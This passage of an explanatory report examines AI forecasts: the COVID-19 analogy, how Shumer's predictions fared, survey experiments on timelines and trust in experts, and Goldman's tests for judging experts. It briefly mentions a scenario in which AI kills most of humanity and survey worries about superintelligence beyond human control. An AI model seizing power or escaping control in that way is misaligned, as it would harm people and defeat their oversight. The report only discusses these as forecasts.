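| Feature | COVID-19 in late February 2020 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured growth | Cases outside China doubled about every five days | Time horizon on software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months |
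| Cause of growth | Infected people infected others | Spending, computing power and research, with growing help from AI |
| Ceiling | World population | Unknown |
| Delay before visible effects | Weeks | Unknown, probably years in many fields |
| Choice | People caught the virus without choosing to | People and organisations decide whether to use AI |
| Time needed to check a forecast | One or two weeks | Months or years |

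Both growth rates come from measurements, but only the virus's growth rate measured harm directly. A fairly stable share of infected people needed hospital treatment, so a forecaster could multiply projected cases by that share to estimate when hospitals would fill up. No such ratio converts a time horizon into lost jobs or higher output. This is the most serious weakness of the comparison, because even a perfect forecast of METR's curve would leave the economic effects uncertain.

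Unlike the spread of the virus, AI development also depends on funding, which companies could stop providing. AI's contribution to AI research is more like contagion, but it still requires companies to supply computing power.

In *AI Is Not Covid*, John Coogan, who co-hosts the technology show TBPN, objects that infections followed a logistic curve because there are only 8 billion people to infect. He thinks AI has far more room to grow if its power depends on energy, since humanity could in principle use at least ten trillion times as much energy as it does now. However, he expects bottlenecks to make the change feel like a series of S-curves, with time to adjust. Growth can still do harm before it nears a ceiling. Recorded cases outside China doubled about eight times between 30 January and 9 March 2020, while nearly everyone in the world was still uninfected. Bottlenecks are a better reason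 than a ceiling to expect slower change.

One such bottleneck, according to Kahn, is that legal arguments and treatment plans have no equivalent of the automatic tests that programmers run on code. On GDPval, human experts agreed with each other about the quality of AI's work only 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Kahn infers that an automated check might be wrong in a third of cases, which most companies could not accept. This is too pessimistic, because experts naturally disagree when two pieces of work are about equally good, and the grader agreed with them almost as often as they agreed with each other. Still, work that is expensive to check is harder to hand over to a machine. Kahn himself expects AI to transform knowledge work by 2029, so he disagrees with Shumer more about how fast the change will come than about whether it will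 happen.

The comparison works best for the delay before visible effects. COVID-19 deaths typically occurred about three weeks after infection. When cases doubled every three days, infections grew 128-fold in that time, so a low death count was poor evidence of safety. Nobody knows the corresponding delay for AI. If organisations took three years to make good use of a new capability, time horizons would grow about 35-fold in the meantime, even at the old seven-month doubling time. Unlike the course of an illness, this delay depends on people's decisions and can become longer.

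Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, object most strongly to the idea that AI simply happens to people. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing* (2026), they point out that Shumer himself directs the AI in plain English and that anyone else can do the same. They accept that AI completes complex tasks at record speed, but they fear that comparing it with a pandemic will frighten people away from useful tools and push legislators to restrict them. They themselves campaign for laws that limit government restrictions on AI.

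Their argument fits people who use AI for their own projects better than it fits employees. Someone who never uses AI can still lose a job because an employer or competitor does. But even an employer has to buy the technology, connect it to existing systems and accept liability for its mistakes. Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* contrasts this with COVID-19, which spread regardless of markets, regulations and purchasing rules. In 2020, doing nothing let the virus spread, whereas an organisation that does nothing about AI usually delays the effects on its own work.

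The risk from AI is also less evenly spread. Coogan notes that almost anyone could catch COVID-19, but that coding agents matter much less to a surgeon or teacher than to a programmer. One of his readers called AI "reverse COVID", because people who work with their hands and meet others face to face have the least to worry about.

### Which claim the comparison supports

Even taken literally, the comparison does not support a forecast of drastic change within weeks or months. Cases outside China were doubling about every four days around the start of March 2020, so they doubled about five times in the three weeks Shumer's opening describes. AI's time horizon takes 18 months to double five times at METR's latest rate and almost three years at the old one. These figures exclude any delay in putting the new capability to use.

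Normal job figures in late 2026 would be weak evidence against a forecast that AI will cause rapid disruption by 2030, but fairly strong evidence against a forecast of disruption within months. Some invented percentages illustrate why. Suppose the chance of normal figures is 95% if change will be slow and 70% if rapid disruption will come by 2030. Someone who considered the two equally likely and then saw normal figures should lower the probability of rapid disruption only from 50% to 42%. If the forecast were instead for disruption within months, and the chance of normal figures under it were only 20%, the same observation would lower the forecast's probability from 50% to 17%.

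The modest claim rebuts one bad argument for dismissing AI, but it is not a reason to expect large effects. People remember February 2020 because COVID-19 cases kept growing. They could also compare AI with the swine flu of 2009, which killed far fewer people than planners had feared, or with self-driving cars in 2019. Choosing the pandemic assumes that the warnings about AI will also come true, and only evidence about AI can show whether they will.

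### Shumer's forecasts ten months later

On software, Shumer's forecasts have held up well. He declared that the debate about whether AI was "hitting a wall" was over, and progress then sped up. His forecast that AI would complete tasks lasting days within a year came true early, at least at a 50% success rate on tasks with checkable answers. METR's figure for November 2026 was 27 hours, which is more than three working days.

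AI also became able to do some much longer tasks earlier than he had predicted. In April, METR reported that AI agents could complete some coding tasks that take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that time horizons on such easily checked software tasks are about 20 times as long as on METR's usual set. Its author had expected a factor of about four.

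Shumer was less accurate about how quickly AI becomes reliable. He told readers that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, they could be almost certain that it would do the task nearly perfectly in six months. METR's success curve implies much slower improvement. Suppose AI succeeds at a task half the time, and its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, its success rate on that task would reach about 73% after six months and 94% after about 17 months.

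There is also little sign that AI does most professionals' jobs better than they do. In November 2026, METR still found models weak at work requiring judgement, and Naam's figures suggest that AI does much worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's. Shumer thought AI would most likely reach this point in less than a year, a period that ends in February 2027.

The labour market has changed much less than the technology. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact of AI on American jobs. Shumer had relied on a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, but hiring had weakened. Coogan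 had cited a gain of 130,000 jobs in January as a sign of health, but HRD America reported a loss of 6,000 in November. A single month's figure cannot establish whether AI was responsible.

The unemployment rate would reveal mass job losses but could miss the early ones. If entry-level white-collar jobs made up a tenth of all jobs, losing half of them could add about five percentage points to unemployment, while losing one in twenty of them would add at most half a point. The November figure is therefore strong evidence that nothing on the scale of Amodei's prediction has happened yet, but weak evidence about particular occupations. His prediction also allowed five years, and several of them remain.

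In late November, the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that 2027 could be the last "normal year" as AI transforms white-collar work (Ramesh, 2026, *AI investor loses $30B, warns 2027 could be the last 'normal year'*). Unless he defines "normal", for example by naming an unemployment rate, his supporters and critics could still disagree in 2028 about whether he was right.

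## Survey experiments on AI forecasts and trust in experts

Warnings like Shumer's and Aschenbrenner's usually give a date in the near future. Survey experiments suggest that changing the date has little effect on what people expect or which policies they want. Arguments about what AI will do have somewhat larger effects, mostly on people who are new to the subject. Few people can check an AI forecast for themselves, so their view of it depends heavily on which experts they trust and why.

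### Forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The term meant AI that could replace many kinds of workers, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. A control group received no date. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, said how much they worried about losing work, and rated policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

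The experiment drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are unlikely or distant in time, space or social terms. If a threat two years away feels more concrete than one 36 years away, it should cause more worry and more demand for protection. The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally increased neither. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the forecasts also made little difference to when people expected job losses.

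Of the three dates, only 2060 significantly increased worry. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, this was worry about losing a job within the next decade, which makes the result stranger, because a forecast for 2060 should be reassuring about the next ten years. Menon and Zhang suggest that the distant date seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption, but their design did not test this. If they are right, readers must have accepted the general message that AI threatens jobs while ignoring its date.

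The 2060 result may also be due to chance. With three comparisons against a control group, there is up to a 14% chance that at least one looks significant by accident. A significant result for only one date also does not establish that the three groups differed from one another. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two groups and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The evidence that the date had no large effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 2060 result.

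The underlying theory has also lost support. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*, repeated four basic tests of it with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The effect of distance in time on abstract thinking was 0.92 standard deviations in the original study, but the 95% confidence interval in the replication was 0.003 to 0.16. If moving an event in time barely changes how abstractly people think about it, there is less reason to expect a new date to change how much they worry.

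Menon and Zhang may be unfair to the people who read the forecast for 2026 when they call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". The year is almost over and AI has not replaced workers on anything like the scale described, so those readers were right not to revise their plans. An experiment that finds people unmoved cannot by itself show whether they ignored good evidence or sensibly discounted a weak claim.

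### Political statements and headlines

People respond more when a text argues for a particular view of AI's effects. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before collecting data. In the control group, only 24% knew that language models work by prediction, but 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

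The other participants read an invented political statement. The optimistic version promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. The table shows each group's difference from the control group, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a concern |
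|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

Menon and Zhang might have missed effects of this size. With 610 people in each group, they would have had about a 70% chance of detecting a 6.7-point difference on the same question, and about a 30% chance of detecting a 4-point one. The texts also differed in that each political statement promised policies to match its forecast, such as protection for workers in the pessimistic version, so readers may have supported those policies without changing their view of the future.

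The statements had the most influence on people who had started with the opposite view, so they reduced polarisation. They did not encourage people to act, and reading the optimistic or the balanced statement made people about three points less willing to sign one of three petitions about AI on Change.org. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did. That gap is large enough to cast doubt on what people say they would do about AI, even though signing a petition on another website takes some effort.

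Warnings of catastrophe can also raise concern, though critics fear that they distract people from present problems such as biased decisions and disinformation. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues at the University of Zurich ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, described in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others saw headlines about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which remained the greater worry in every case. People evidently do not dismiss dramatic forecasts altogether, though concern expressed just after reading a headline may not last.

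### AI experts and a Harvard audience

Specialists seem harder to persuade than the public. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students rated nine statements about the risks of AI. They were then given one of four short texts at random, and 87 continued past the reading. The texts included an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling advanced AI, Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future, and a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Ratings afterwards moved slightly towards concern, but by too little to rule out chance.

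This is weak evidence that experts cannot be persuaded. About 22 people read each text, so the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if the difference was about 0.85 standard deviations, which is very large for a five-minute reading. Only about a tenth of the people who received the survey answered it. Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety research worried less about catastrophe, and suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. But the correlation was weak, and people who are already worried have more reason to read that research.

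In written comments, one expert complained that the reading extrapolated "naively from a graph" and added that anyone able to predict the future from trends would be rich from the stock market. The comparison is poor because traders buy a share as soon as they see a predictable rise coming, which removes the pattern. Nothing similar happens to the cost of solar panels, and Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts showed that such costs often do follow their past trend. The same expert noted that Moore's law, continued for long enough, would require impossibly small transistors, a version of the familiar objection that every exponential levels off. Another expert made the better point that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons need not be as intelligent as a brain. This objection also applies to Hans Moravec's forecasts.

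An event at Harvard in March 2026 had a clearer effect. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him in a moderated conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the event. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys, estimating the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

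| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and its estimates were high from the start. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher's answer to a similar question was 5%. The study also had no control group, and 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who left or lost interest were mostly unconvinced, the average change is too high. Soares was also reporting on the effect of his own talk. The pattern across rows is more informative than the average because it fits Field's results. People who have already heard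 the arguments have less reason to change their minds when they hear them again. However, the result in the expert row depends on two people who lowered their estimates.

### What the public expects

If people already expected human-level AI very soon, a forecast for 2026 would give them little new information. One American survey suggests that they did. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to the minds and moral status of AI, found that the median respondent expected artificial general intelligence in two years. Other surveys suggest that the public expects slower progress than experts do. These include *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025), which surveyed 1,026 Swedes in 2024, and a Forecasting Research Institute survey of the public and its expert panel in spring 2026.

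| Survey | What it asked about | The public's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, United States, 2023 | General AI, human-level AI and superintelligence, none of them defined | Medians of 2, 5 and 5 years |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, Sweden, 2024 | Computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28.4% expected it at all, typically in more than 20 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks lasting eight hours or more | Median of 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters |

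Wording probably explains most of the conflict. Someone who had just tried ChatGPT in 2023 might have thought that "general" AI was almost there, since it could talk about nearly anything. The Swedish survey set a much higher standard. It also asked first whether such machines would ever exist, and only then when. Most people said they never would, so the median Swedish answer was "never". A survey that asks only for a number of years may hide that answer.

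Many respondents seem to have had no settled forecast. The Americans expected superintelligence to arrive as soon as human-level AI. More Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that could do every job as well as people. In *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat and Ladak found that people's forecasts varied with their politics and with how readily they attributed minds and human qualities to machines. These traits have little to do with how fast the technology is improving.

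Opinions on policy are also sensitive to wording. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI down, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. The figures add up to 108%, so some people probably agreed with whichever statement they saw.

Even a sincere belief may have little influence on behaviour. Someone can say in a survey that superintelligence is five years away and still take out a 30-year mortgage, because the answer doesn't commit them to anything and nobody has explained what the belief implies. Battiston and colleagues' experiment, for example, found a gap between promised and actual signatures. A poll showing short public timelines therefore does not establish that the public has accepted the forecasts of people like Kokotajlo.

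### Trust in companies and government

Most Americans distrust the companies that make many of these forecasts. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. The full results (Pew Research Center, 2026) allow a comparison with August 2024.

| Confidence in | A great deal or quite a bit, 2024 | 2026 | Not too much or none, 2024 | 2026 |
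|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 8% | 8% | 59% | 59% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 7% | 5% | 62% | 67% |

Over the same period, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, although the question changed slightly. Wider use therefore did not bring more trust in the companies. In a YouGov (2026) poll the same month, 58% said they trusted AI itself not much or not at all.

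People can distrust AI companies and still believe their forecasts. Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, and only 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Many people apparently accept that AI is improving fast and distrust the companies partly for that reason. Someone who thinks a company is reckless may take its predictions more seriously.

The public is also less optimistic than specialists about AI's benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Only 16% of respondents to Gottfried and colleagues' survey expected a positive effect on society over the same period, but 31% chose another option, "equally positive and negative", so it is safer to compare the public with experts who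 answered the same question.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A person who distrusts companies still has to decide whom to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) examines how a novice who cannot judge a subject directly can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other assessments of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

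Novices usually cannot tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but they can watch experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because they may come from practice in debating.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi said that claims that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030 are "completely baseless", because nobody can specify what a machine would have to do to build a smarter one. Häggström (2026), her colleague at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, replied in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that this argument would rule out forecasting any invention before someone knew how to make it. Readers with no technical knowledge can test the argument against history. Around 1990, people who followed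 chess computers rightly expected one to beat the world champion, although nobody had yet built a program that could. The reply shows that people can forecast an invention without knowing how to build it, but not that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030.

Counting experts is less reliable than it looks. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a claim H. The likelihood ratio for their combined evidence is

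[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H) / P(Y believes H | X does, not H)].

If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether or not H is true, the second bracket equals one and Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. For example, suppose X believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A novice who starts with 50% confidence in H should move to 80% after hearing that X believes it. Agreement from an equally reliable and fully independent Y should raise this to 94%, while agreement from a thousand people who always follow X should leave it at 80%. If Y is partly independent, and agrees with X in 90% of cases when X is right and 60% when X is wrong, Y's agreement should raise the novice's confidence to 86%.

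This matters for AI because many forecasts rely on the same evidence. People who repost METR's chart are not making separate measurements, and several of the methods behind *AI 2027*'s November update used data from Anthropic. Sceptics who repeat that every exponential becomes an S-curve are not independent of one another either. Goldman would still give weight to agreement among scientists who criticise each other's work, since each could have noticed a mistake that the others missed.

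Credentials are a weak guide to which AI forecasts to trust, because highly credentialed people disagree sharply. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers it practically zero. Credentials are also evidence of skill at a particular kind of work. Hinton's mistake about radiologists suggests that someone can know how to build AI without knowing how hospitals will use it.

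### Experts who know most and gain most

Employees of AI companies see unreleased models and internal data before anyone else, but they may also own shares and want to attract investors, customers and recruits. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap may have causes other than bias, such as companies choosing to study their more promising drugs. Even so, the gap is a reason to give less weight to a favourable result from a company and more to an unfavourable one.

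The same method works for AI only if listeners know the direction of the bias. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. On this view, even a frightening forecast helps their companies. But it also gives governments a reason to regulate those companies and customers a reason to avoid them. The direction of the bias is also unclear in the case of Anthropic's head of economics, who said he saw no significant impact on American jobs. His statement is more credible because it contradicted his chief executive's warning, but it could also benefit a company accused of destroying jobs.

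The journalist Hamilton Nolan thinks people spend too much time on motives. In *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, he writes that Anthropic used his book without permission to train its models and went on to make its chief executive a billionaire, and that his anger about this is separate from the question of what people should fear. He is right about arguments and measurements that others can check, but his view is less convincing for claims that rest on the speaker's word, such as how capable an unreleased model is.

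As a rough illustration, if a company leader would predict rapid progress 90% of the time when it was coming and 60% of the time when it was not, the prediction should raise a listener's estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 50% to 60%. That change is modest, but ignoring company staff altogether would throw away information that few others have. Outside evaluators can provide a better check if the company lets them see the evidence and publish what they find. METR's study of Anthropic came close to this, although readers still have to take part of it on trust because of Anthropic's redactions.

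### Bregman's change of sides

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can use them without being able to judge technical claims, because a claim that only an expert can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Only an astronomer can work out that a given city will have an eclipse in a century's time, but on the day everyone there can see whether the astronomer was right. An expert who repeatedly picks the right answer from many possible ones is also unlikely to have just been lucky.

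In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, published on 11 November, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) recalls that he used to agree with critics who called AI a con, and thought that young researchers who worried about rogue AI were wasting their talent. He changed his mind after AI began solving hundreds of open problems in mathematics, which led him to go back and see what each side had predicted.

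Among the sceptics, Bregman had believed the writer Ed Zitron. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and judged all but one wrong. In 2024 Zitron declared that generative AI had peaked. In 2025 he said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should be fired. A year later Gemini had 750 million. Bregman also found Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, written when Kokotajlo had no job in the industry. Kokotajlo predicted that by 2026 hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots and that AI agents would browse the web and carry out tasks independently. Both predictions came true.

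Bregman was right to revise his view of these two writers. Kokotajlo's predictions were too specific for luck to be a good explanation, and he made them before he had anything obvious to sell. But two people are a small sample, and Bregman presents them as typical of their camps. Comparing Musk's forecasts with those of economists who expected little change in employment would have favoured the sceptics. Zitron's 26 predictions are also weaker evidence than their number suggests if most of them followed from one mistaken belief, that AI was about to stall.

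The essay also goes further than its evidence in its subtitle, which says that the world is five months ahead of the forecasters' scariest predictions. That figure comes from the *AI 2027* authors' calculation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The same authors had found in August that, on the scenario's quantitative measures as a whole, events were moving more slowly than in the scenario. Bregman also cites striking numbers from Anthropic, which has an interest in them. They show that AI led 1% of the company's AI research tasks in March and 26% in August.

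Bregman grants the sceptics a point when he asks why the world still feels normal, and he credits the forecasters with being right about capabilities. A good record on capabilities is a reason to trust someone's next forecast of what AI will be able to do, but less of a reason to trust their forecasts of how quickly employers will use it or whether it will turn against people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

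Goldman's test also comes too late for the most extreme predictions. In one ending of *AI 2027*, AI kills most of humanity in 2030, and nobody could use that outcome to decide whom to trust. Until then, novices can only check the smaller steps that come earlier in the scenario, such as whether AI takes over most of the research at a leading company in 2027.
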